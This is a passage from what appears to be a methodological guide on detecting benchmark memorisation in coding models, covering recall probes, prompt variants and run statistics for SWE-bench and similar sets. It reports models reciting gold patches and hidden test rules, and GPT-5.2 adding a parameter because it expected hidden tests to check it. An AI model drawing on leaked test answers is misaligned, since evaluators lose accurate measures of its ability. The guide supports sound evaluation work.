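1. GPT-5 received the case number, the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and wrote a probe for the target model.
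2. A judge model assessed how much new information about the case the reply contained and rated the evidence from "none" to "strong".
3. GPT-5 revised its approach and tried again, for up to 15 turns. It could change the system instructions, the request and the opening words of the target's reply.
4. If the evidence was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

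The fourth step matters because GPT-5 had the answer in front of it and could easily have included part of it in a prompt.

The most convincing published example is the Django username bug. GPT-5 prompted Gemini with only the case number and a request for the exact task text and patch, and started Gemini's reply with a phrase about being precise. Gemini described the faulty pattern and produced a patch that replaced `$` with `\Z` in both places, in the right file and at the right line numbers. Gemini could not have worked out the bug from the case number, which identifies only the project and the pull request.

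OpenAI's other two examples are weaker. Claude correctly quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code from Astropy, but the prompt had already described the change. The fix deleted all six lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before it. Claude had clearly memorised that part of the project, but not necessarily the fix.

The prompt for a case about Django's login code included the requirement that the code not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that was not in the prompt. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. A programmer might also have guessed the password check without having seen the patch.

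OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not report how many of the 500 cases produced strong evidence, so the audit gives no leakage rate. The same search on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation and no complete gold patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro at the time but later stopped doing so.

### Details that the task never states

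OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 cases that the company considered almost impossible. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 cases that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the cases. In 35.5% of the cases, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8%, they checked behavior that the issue did not describe.

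In the Django case whose tests require the parameter `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 placed the parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2 and reasoned that the code it had been given might predate it. It decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behavior. This is stronger evidence about the score than a recited patch, because GPT-5.2 was using its memory while solving the case. It may have remembered the parameter from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark.

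Hidden tests sometimes require a name that the task never states, as in the Pylint case with `get_annotation`. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) gives another example, from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, where the tests require a function called `get_best_parsable_locale`. The original programmer chose this name freely, and someone who had never seen the fix would be unlikely to choose the same one.

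Other names are easier to guess. The paper grades how hard a detail is to recover without the reference solution:

| Grade | Where the detail could come from |
|---|---|
| 0 | The issue states it |
| 1 | It is in the repository |
| 2 | Convention suggests it |
| 3 | The original programmer chose it freely |

A language model gave 160 names from SWE-bench Pro an average grade of 1.88, so many were at least partly guessable. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 38 of 68 cases in which the fix and the tests shared a new name, with no added hint about the name. Passing such a case therefore does not prove recall, and an evaluator should give most weight to details of grade 3. The evaluator can check how guessable a name is by counting how often it appears in answers from a model whose training data ends before the fix.

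Longer details are usually better evidence of memorization, because a model is much less likely to produce a whole sentence by chance than a short name. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) distinguishes details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error, from arbitrary choices, such as the exact wording of a message. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example from Django in which the tests check the full text of a warning that the task does not provide.

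Evaluators sometimes change a name that a task requires but does not state, to see whether the model still passes, but the result is easy to misread. *ALIAS* (2026) tests models on TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems should behave. On 78 tasks that required an unstated name, 11.3% of answers were correct. When the researchers replaced the required names with random ones, no answers were correct. A model has no way to produce a random name it was not given, so this drop was inevitable and is not evidence of memorisation. The original 11.3% is more informative because those answers contained names missing from the task, which the model must have either recalled or guessed.

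Searching a model's answers for names from the original solution has similar problems. *DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark for a database query language, includes such a search, but many of the names it flagged were ordinary words for common ideas. The search also misses a model that recalls the structure of a solution but uses the names in the prompt.

A better test is to change the task so that it contradicts what the model may have memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) did this with Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. A model that had guessed the rule from the task should have followed the new one.

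*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated part of the study on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach and sets no limits on the voices. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked for its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. A language model identified these rules, and some may be lucky guesses. For example, choirs have customary vocal ranges.

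### Finding the file without the repository

Another test for memorisation is whether a model can locate a bug in code it has not been shown. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used this test and two others in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*.

- **File paths.** The model receives the project's name and the issue text, and has to name a file that the fix changed.
- **Missing functions.** The model receives the issue and the faulty file with the relevant functions removed, and has to write them. It knows their names but not their parameters or descriptions. The score is the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also occur in the reference solution.
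- **Code continuation.** The model receives only the code before an edited passage and has to continue it. A case counts if at least one edited passage matches the reference solution exactly.

They ran the first two probes on SWE-bench Verified and five comparison sets. In the table, the average covers ten models. The overlap column gives the highest score on the missing-function probe, which Claude 4 Opus achieved in every row.

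| Test set | Cases | File path, o3 | File path, average | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench cases | 200 | 69% | 64% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 13.9% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 43% | 34% | 18.1% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 30% | 25% | 16.4% |

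The paper's text puts accuracy on other popular projects at no more than 53%, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. RefactorBench is a poor comparison because its instructions average only 15 tokens, and the C# set is a poor one because it uses a different language.

The models' average accuracy fell from 67% to 50% on newer issues from the same projects. If they had scored well simply because they know where things are in these projects, they should have done about as well on the newer issues. They also averaged 50% on other popular projects, so knowledge of the 12 SWE-bench projects gave them no visible advantage on newer issues. Liang and colleagues attribute the low scores on other projects partly to a bias towards SWE-bench's projects, but the equal averages count against this explanation.

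Clearer writing is not a good explanation for the higher accuracy on SWE-bench Verified either. Reviewers chose the Verified cases partly because their issues were clear, but average accuracy was still 64% on SWE-bench cases that are not in Verified. After Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mention the file path, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% on newer issues and 47% on other projects.

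The newer issues may be harder, or may involve files that changed after the models were trained. Most date from after SWE-bench was created, but not necessarily from after each model's training cutoff, so some of their fixes may also have leaked. The results are better explained by memorisation of particular cases than by general knowledge of the projects, but the 17-point gap does not measure how much leaked.

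In the missing-function probe, much of the matching text may come from the function before it was fixed. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both the faulty and the corrected versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the corrected version, by about 3 to 6 percentage points. On newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the faulty version. This suggests the Claude models had memorised some fixes, although a model that works out the correct fix will also write something closer to the corrected version.

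The code-continuation probe found matches in 11.7% of cases for o3-mini and 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. These figures are hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues did not run the probe on fresh code, and a single predictable line can count as a match.

### The December 2025 file-location study

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list the files that a fix would change. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from five other Python projects in a dataset called BeetleBox, and with two sets from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new issues. The models received either the issue alone or the issue with a list of the project's files. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

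| Test set | Issue only, all files correct | Issue only, at least one correct | With file list, at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise that the models were about six times better at finding the edited files on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox. That comparison requires every file to be correct, which is harder when a fix changes many files. If one correct file is enough, the gap narrows to 73% on SWE-bench Verified against 43% on BeetleBox.

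When given the file list, Claude did slightly better on the January SWE-rebench issues than on SWE-bench Verified, so those issues were not harder to locate in general. Without the list, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on the January issues but by only 11 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude could evidently recall many of the file paths in SWE-bench's projects. It could have learned them from the projects' code or from the benchmark cases, and the study has no newer issues from the same projects to show which.

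### ChatGPT and three program-repair benchmarks

Different measures of memorisation can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on Defects4J, BugsInPy and HumanEval-Java, a set of Java bugs made from HumanEval. The researchers gave the model the benchmark's name, the bug's number and the first four lines of the corrected function, and asked it to complete the patch. They counted two-line passages that matched the real patch, and used a version of perplexity to measure how much probability the model assigned to its own text.

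| Benchmark | Matching passages per answer | Adjusted perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| HumanEval-Java | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| BugsInPy | 0.11 | 1.38 |

More matches and lower perplexity both count as signs of memorisation. Defects4J has the most matches, but HumanEval-Java has the lowest perplexity. The match count is the more direct evidence, because a model can assign high probability to text that is nothing like the real patch. The adjusted perplexity also leaves out the least likely tokens, those to which the model assigned a probability below about 7%.

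Even the match counts need to be compared with counts for fresh code. Two of the benchmarks are in Java and BugsInPy is in Python. Java code is more repetitive, so some of the difference in match counts between the benchmarks may not come from memorisation. Li and colleagues also found that ChatGPT could not give the number of projects in BugsInPy, but a model could fail this question and still have memorised many of the benchmark's fixes.

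### When a match is not memorisation

The simplest false positive in a memorisation test occurs when the prompt contains the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* by asking a model to repeat a passage. The model repeats new passages as often as passages from its training data, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

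A model can also reproduce text without having memorised it in less obvious cases. One published method searches for a short, strange prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a well-known quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2, but it worked just as well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. In the base-model experiment, all four models appeared to have memorised 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a language benchmark. Its items come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can often produce one item by slightly changing the other.

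Short matches are unreliable evidence of memorisation even when the prompt doesn't contain them. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2, a language model, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the older passages, while the estimated false-positive rate from the newer ones was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Many bug fixes are shorter than 10 tokens, so reproducing only the changed code is weak evidence that the model memorised the fix.

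To set a fair threshold, Cooper and colleagues run the same probe on control texts that the model cannot have seen. If there are N controls and r of them score at least as high as the suspected text, then

p = (1 + r) / (N + 1).

A small p means that the model rarely does so well on unseen text. If an evaluator has 99 fresh bug fixes and none scores as high as the Django fix, p is 1/100. If the evaluator applies a threshold of 0.01 to 500 clean cases, about five will look memorised by chance.

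The calculation is valid only if the controls resemble the benchmark cases and go through the same procedure. In an audit like OpenAI's, GPT-5 would also need the gold patch for each fresh task and the same 15 turns to probe the target model.

### When a failed probe proves nothing

A model may have memorised a case but refuse to reproduce it. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method of asking a model for the first items of a dataset. GPT-4 never supplied them, even for datasets that it could partly reproduce with other prompts. They suspect that its safeguards against copying protected text prevented it from answering.

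Strict matching can also hide memorisation. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, probably because it had memorised the original solutions. Anyone testing only HumanEval+ would have badly underestimated how many problems had leaked.

Chance matters as well, because models vary their answers. If a model has probability q of producing the memorised text on each independent attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

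1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of reproducing a benchmark case on each attempt, 15 independent attempts have a 1.5% chance of reproducing it at least once, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. Changing the prompt can raise or lower the chance per attempt, so an evaluator should report the prompts as well as the number of attempts.

Some memorised text is practically impossible to obtain by asking the model for it. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue passages from *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, and used a newer novel by the same author as the control. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but even 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of it word for word. Detecting the rest requires the model's token probabilities, which an evaluator with only a chat window doesn't have.

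## Writing the prompt variants

Unlike recall probes, prompt variants still ask the model to do the task, but with a changed prompt. The model's perturbation sensitivity is how much its score drops, if at all. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measures this for several kinds of coding task. A drop can reveal different things depending on what the evaluator changed.

| Kind of change | What changes | Recall it could disturb | Recall it leaves untouched |
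|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Instructions and layout around the case | Recall tied to a familiar prompt format | Everything memorised about the case itself |
| Identifying details | Project name, case number, function name | Recall triggered by a label | Recall triggered by the problem text or code |
| Paraphrase | Wording of the problem | Recall triggered by exact sentences | Recall triggered by names, code or the general idea |
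| Renaming | Names in the supplied code | Recall of names and file locations | Memorised methods and code structure |
| Restructuring | Form of the supplied code, but not its behaviour | Recall triggered by familiar lines | The memorised idea behind the solution |
| New requirement | The correct answer | Reciting the old solution | Memorised solutions to the new version |

A new requirement goes further than an ordinary variant, because it turns the case into a different task.

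The examples below all start from a version of HumanEval's `longest` problem with simpler wording and a helper function, `lengths`, added so that there is code to restructure.

```python
# HumanEval/12. Complete the last function.

def lengths(strings):
    result = []
    for s in strings:
        result.append(len(s))
    return result

def longest(strings):
    """Return the longest string in the list. If several
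    strings share that length, return the first of them.
    Return None if the list is empty."""
```

The reference solution is:

```python
    if not strings:
        return None
    sizes = lengths(strings)
    return strings[sizes.index(max(sizes))]
```

Suppose there are three hidden tests: `[]` should give `None`, `["a", "b", "c"]` should give `"a"`, and `["a", "bb", "ccc"]` should give `"ccc"`.

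### The template and the labels

A new template replaces only the first line:

```python
# You are a careful Python programmer. Read the code below,
# write the missing function body and reply with code only.
```

Changing the template leaves the rest of the prompt the same, so a model that has memorised `longest` can recognise it as easily as before. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited HumanEval solutions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and it would still have them memorised if the prompt had a new first line. An unchanged score under a new template is therefore no evidence against recall. Template variants are still useful for measuring how much the score moves when only the formatting changes. If a deeper change lowers the score by no more than that, the drop is weak evidence of recall.

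Removing identifying details deletes `HumanEval/12` and gives the function a neutral name, which the tests then have to use as well:

```python
def solve(strings):
```

This can prevent the kind of recall that OpenAI found when Gemini produced a Django patch from little more than a case number. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly left the project name, the bug number and the human-written bug report out of the prompt when they tested whether GPT-4o mini could locate bugs from Defects4J. However, the model still read the project's methods, tests and error messages, which often contain enough distinctive names to identify a well-known project.

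### The wording of the problem

A paraphrase changes the description but keeps every requirement:

```python
    """Given some strings, find the one with the most
    characters. In a tie, pick whichever comes earliest.
    If there are no strings, the result is None."""
```

Rewording alone usually has little effect on scores. When Chen and colleagues reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified for *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, the pass rates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini did not change, and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash fell by 2 percentage points. Stable scores do not rule out recall, because a model can still recall the solution to a paraphrased problem. The model may also have seen the paraphrase before. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function to find the perimeter of a square, and Matton and colleagues found "Calculate the perimeter of a square" in the synthetic dataset evol-instruct.

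A bolder paraphrase moves the problem to a new setting:

```python
    """A photo site wants to feature its longest caption.
    Return that caption from the list. If several are equally
    long, return the one nearest the start of the list.
    Return None if there are no captions."""
```

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the prompt variants in *DyCodeEval*. In one original problem, the task is to write a function that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the variant, a developer of a recommendation system needs to split users' posts into words to find keywords.

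To test the method, the researchers trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B on leaked benchmark cases. Training raised its chance of solving an original problem within three attempts from 22% to 82%. When each attempt used a different setting, training lowered that chance from 17% to 13%. The new settings removed the whole benefit of the leak, at least for a small model trained directly on the cases. But models without this training also did 4 to 11 points worse on the new settings than on the originals. Either their training data also included some of the originals, or the new versions were harder. The second explanation is plausible, because the researchers noticed that some rewrites included enough extra information to confuse a reader.

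Paraphrases can also drop a requirement without anyone noticing:

```python
    """Return the longest string in the list, or None if
    the list is empty."""
```

This version doesn't specify how to handle ties. For a non-empty list, a model might reasonably answer with `sorted(strings, key=len)[-1]`. For `["a", "b", "c"]`, that returns `"c"`, which fails the hidden test. The faulty paraphrase favors a model that remembers the original. Running the reference solution would not reveal the mistake, because neither the solution nor the tests have changed. Someone has to compare the two descriptions requirement by requirement.

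Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Chen, Pusarla and Ray checked a sample of their rewrites by hand and found that 95% were consistent with the original problem. When they used the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the rewrites, the share fell to 83%.

### Names and structure in the code

Renaming changes the names in the supplied code:

```python
def sizes_of(items):
    out = []
    for x in items:
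        out.append(len(x))
    return out

def longest(items):
```

Restructuring keeps the names but writes the code differently:

```python
def lengths(strings):
    return [len(s) for s in strings]
```

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of change to existing benchmarks. The models tested had to predict a given program's output or translate the program from Python to Java, rather than write functions from descriptions. In one example, a program returns the first item of a variable called `lists`, and GPT-4o mini correctly predicted `[395, 666, 7, 4]`. After the researchers renamed the variable to `var1`, the model incorrectly answered `395`.

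On CRUXEval, the benchmark for predicting outputs, renaming variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by only 1 to 2 points. The other three, all versions of StarCoder2, dropped by 5 to 21 points. Replacing numbers with simple arithmetic expressions, such as `5` with `7 - 2`, lowered the ten models' scores by 9 to 25 points.

These larger falls are weak evidence of memorisation, because the sums make the task harder by adding arithmetic. The original score also appears to cover all 800 CRUXEval programs, while the changed score covers only the 455 that contained a number the method could replace. If those 455 were harder from the start, models would have scored lower on them even with the numbers unchanged.

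Guan and colleagues got better evidence by training a small Qwen model on CRUXEval. The training roughly tripled the model's score on the original programs but made almost no difference on versions with changed loops, numbers and variable names. The changed versions had the same correct outputs as the originals, so the model's score on them would also have risen if it had still recognised the programs.

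For whole projects, Chen and colleagues tested their changes separately and together. They replaced names consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and limited their rewriting to the code around each bug. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on SWE-bench Verified.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
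| New order of functions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All of these and a reworded issue | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

New names had the largest effect of any single change, but names also carry meaning. "Query" gives a programmer some idea of what a class does, whereas "Ledger" is misleading. To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, the researchers applied all of them to 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 issues (17.27%) before the changes and 19 after. On SWE-bench Verified, it had lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would be fewer than five issues, which chance could easily hide.

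The number of steps the model took is more informative, because it also covers the issues the model failed to solve. The changes increased the number of steps by 76% on SWE-benchVerified but only 8% on the newer issues. Most of the extra steps on SWE-bench Verified went into finding and reading code. This suggests that the model knew where to find code in the famous projects under their usual names, but not that it remembered particular fixes.

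Losing information by replacing names is a bigger problem when the names are in a bug report. In *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025), models had to write tests that reproduce bugs from Defects4J. StarCoder succeeded for 24.1% of the bugs with the original reports, 10.7% when the researchers replaced names with other meaningful ones, and 6.9% when they replaced them with meaningless codes. A test usually has to call the faulty method by name, so part of this drop is probably unrelated to memorisation.

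Some recall may remain after all of these changes, because a model can store what code does without storing its exact text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model's code behaved just like the original, although the two texts had a similarity score of only 0.52 out of 1.

### A new correct answer

Changing the requirement makes the memorised solution wrong:

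```python
def shortest(strings):
    """Return the shortest string in the list. If several
    strings share that length, return the first of them.
    Return None if the list is empty."""
```

The new reference solution replaces `max` with `min`, so the task is about as hard as before. The old tests no longer work, since one of them expects `"ccc"`. The obvious remedy is to keep the inputs and recompute the answers, but that is not enough here:

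| Input | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | `None` | `None` |
| `["a", "b", "c"]` | `"a"` | `"a"` |
| `["a", "bb", "ccc"]` | `"ccc"` | `"a"` |
| `["bb", "a", "ccc"]` (added) | `"ccc"` | `"a"` |

A program that returns the first string in every list would pass the first three tests. Both that program and the memorised solution fail the added test.

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar et al., 2022) is an early study that used altered problems. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on Python problems from the practice website HackerRank. The study changed the problems in three ways and checked Codex's answers with the website's own tests where these still applied.

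| Prompt | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 115 | 115 |
| No description of the input and output format | 100 | 84 |
| First sentence only, without the goal | 88 | 33 |
| Changed goal | 20 | 3 |

Codex solved 111 of the full problems without any examples and the other four with a few examples in the prompt. The 33 successes without a goal are stronger evidence of memorization than the 84 without a format, because HackerRank problems have similar formats and a model could learn the usual ones. In one prompt, the only information was that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of students' marks and other details. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark and read the input in exactly the format specified in the missing text.

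The changed goals were simple, such as asking for the product of a set of numbers instead of the sum. Codex failed 17 of the 20 problems, often by giving the solution to the original problem. A model that can add a set of numbers should be able to multiply them, so these answers are good evidence of recall, although 20 hand-picked problems are too few for a precise estimate.

Karmakar and D'Ambros also proposed problems with blanks that an evaluator can fill in different ways. One asks for a function that doubles every character of one type and triples every character of another, with the types left blank. A problem can have up to 250 versions. Writing tests for each would take too long, so a reference program calculates the right answer for whichever version the evaluator chooses. Codex could write the logical operation XOR, which is in HumanEval, but not the less common NAND or XNOR.

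More recent benchmarks automate these changes. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to change one piece of logic in a reference solution and then write a matching description. One MBPP problem is to convert a number to binary, so 8 becomes `1000`. In the new version, the binary digits must be reversed, so 8 becomes `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original but failed the new version.

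Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, changing the problems' logic lowered pass rates by an average of 11.8% in relative terms on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and by 45.9% on BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark. Rewording the problems without changing their logic lowered pass rates by 0% on MBPP+ and 5.4% on BigCodeBench. Human reviewers judged 91% of the new MBPP+ problems and 79% of the new BigCodeBench problems to be about as hard as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier.

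Part of the drop on BigCodeBench may come from its new tests, which could be stricter than the old ones. The reworded problems kept the old tests, so their results do not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also warn that failing a changed problem does not prove that the model trained on the original. They measure how closely the model's answers resemble the original solution, because a model whose wrong answers don't resemble it is probably not reproducing it from memory.

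*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) extends the approach to code from whole projects. A language model renames variables, restructures the code and changes its numbers and inputs. The researchers then run the changed code to get the new correct answers. To keep the difficulty similar, the changed code must call the same library functions in the same order as the original.

### SWE-bench issues as ordinary requests

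Developers rarely write requests that look like SWE-bench issues. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to turn 381 of the issues into requests of this kind. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks, by an average of 6.4 percentage points overall, 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. To find out why, they gave four of the models several versions of the 192 bug reports. The figures are percentages of bugs fixed.

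| Model | Original issue | Casual wording, all information | Problem and desired behaviour | Problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 45.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 46.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 45.7 |

Casual wording made no significant difference when the request kept all its information. Removing the description of what the code should do lowered scores by 8 points on average. The 6.4-point fall is not evidence of memorisation, because the models had less information to work from. If anything, it suggests that they had not memorised the fixes they stopped producing, since they could have recited a memorised patch without the description. An evaluator who wants to test for recall should use the casual version that keeps all the information.

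### Rules for a valid variant

A drop in score is worth interpreting only if the variant is a fair replacement for the original prompt. Five rules help ensure this.

1. The correct behaviour stays the same. After restructuring a project, Chen and colleagues ran its tests and kept the new version only if the working features still worked and the bug was still there. Otherwise, the rewriting might have fixed the bug by accident.
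2. The variant contains all the information in the original. A reviewer should list the requirements in both versions and compare them, including any that appear only in an example or a function name.
3. The difficulty stays the same. Programmers who have not seen the models' results can judge this, as they did for Zhang and colleagues. Applying the same changes to fresh tasks gives a further check, provided that the model solves enough of them.
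4. The reference solution still passes, once it uses the variant's names. For a new requirement, a new reference solution has to pass and the old one has to fail.
5. The evaluator fixes the variants before seeing any results. This includes deciding how many versions of each case to use and how to combine their scores. Chen and colleagues, for instance, made three versions of every case for each kind of change and averaged the results.

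If a variant turns out to be faulty, the evaluator should remove it for every model and report the removal. Checking only the variants on which a model did badly would bias the result, because faulty variants that were too easy would stay in.

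## Running the variants and measuring the change

The evaluator runs the variants alongside the original prompts and compares the pass rates. The evaluator can attribute a difference to the change in prompt only if nothing else has changed and the difference is larger than usual between two runs of the same prompt.

### The running procedure

1. Use one dated version of the model throughout, and record when each request went out.
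2. Keep the temperature, the reasoning setting, the length limit and any tools the same for every prompt. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token.
3. Collect the same number of answers, preferably at least five, for every case under the original prompt and under each variant.
4. Send the requests in random order, with originals and variants mixed together.
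5. Grade every answer with the same tests on the same software.
6. Report every variant, including those that made no difference.

The model version matters because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If an evaluator ran all the original prompts before such an update and all the variants after it, the update would look like an effect of the wording. Running the originals and variants in random order spreads the update's effect over both. If the provider offers no dated version, the evaluator can run some of the original prompts at the start and again at the end to see whether their pass rate has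 changed.

It is better to run the model at the temperature people normally use and to deal with chance by collecting more answers. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to remove chance, since the model then always takes the most likely token, but Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it will always get the first group right and the second group wrong. This can change the average score, and it makes scores vary more between questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same agent program.

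Selective reporting can distort results as much as a bad setting. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares unreported choices of prompt to p-hacking and cites a study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends recording every change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance allows evaluators to tune prompts to measure a model's best performance. But in a test of wording, tuning only the original prompt would itself produce a drop in score from the original to the variants.

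### How far identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two agent programs at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 cases of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same settings.

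Temperature 0 did not remove this variation, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a token. In one Django case, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One of the runs searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

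A steady overall score can hide many such reversals. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times with the same settings. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of 32 test scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Kaplan recommends measuring this background noise with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. For coding benchmarks, the evaluator can run the original prompts again and treat the new answers as a variant's. The drop in score should be close to zero, and the number of cases that change estimates how many would change by chance.

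The noise also determines how many runs the evaluator needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of full runs per condition that would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level of 0.05:

| Difference to detect | Least noisy agent | Typical agent | Noisiest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

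These numbers are for 500 cases. With 200 similar cases, the evaluator would need about 2.5 times as many runs. The numbers account only for random variation in the model's answers, not for the choice of cases.

### Repeated answers are not extra cases

An evaluator who collects five answers to each of 200 cases has 1,000 answers but still only 200 cases. Suppose the model solves 150 cases every time and fails the other 50 every time. The extra answers add no information about how the model would do on other problems. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of the correct 3.1.

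Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each case first. If sᵢ is the average for case i, s̄ is the average over all n cases, and SE is the standard error, then

SE = √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The same applies to paraphrases of one case. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two test sets and counted each question, not each paraphrase, as an independent unit.

Different cases can also be related. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Cases from one software project may also be related, so an evaluator could group SWE-bench cases by project when calculating the standard error. This would give only a rough estimate, because the cases come from few projects.

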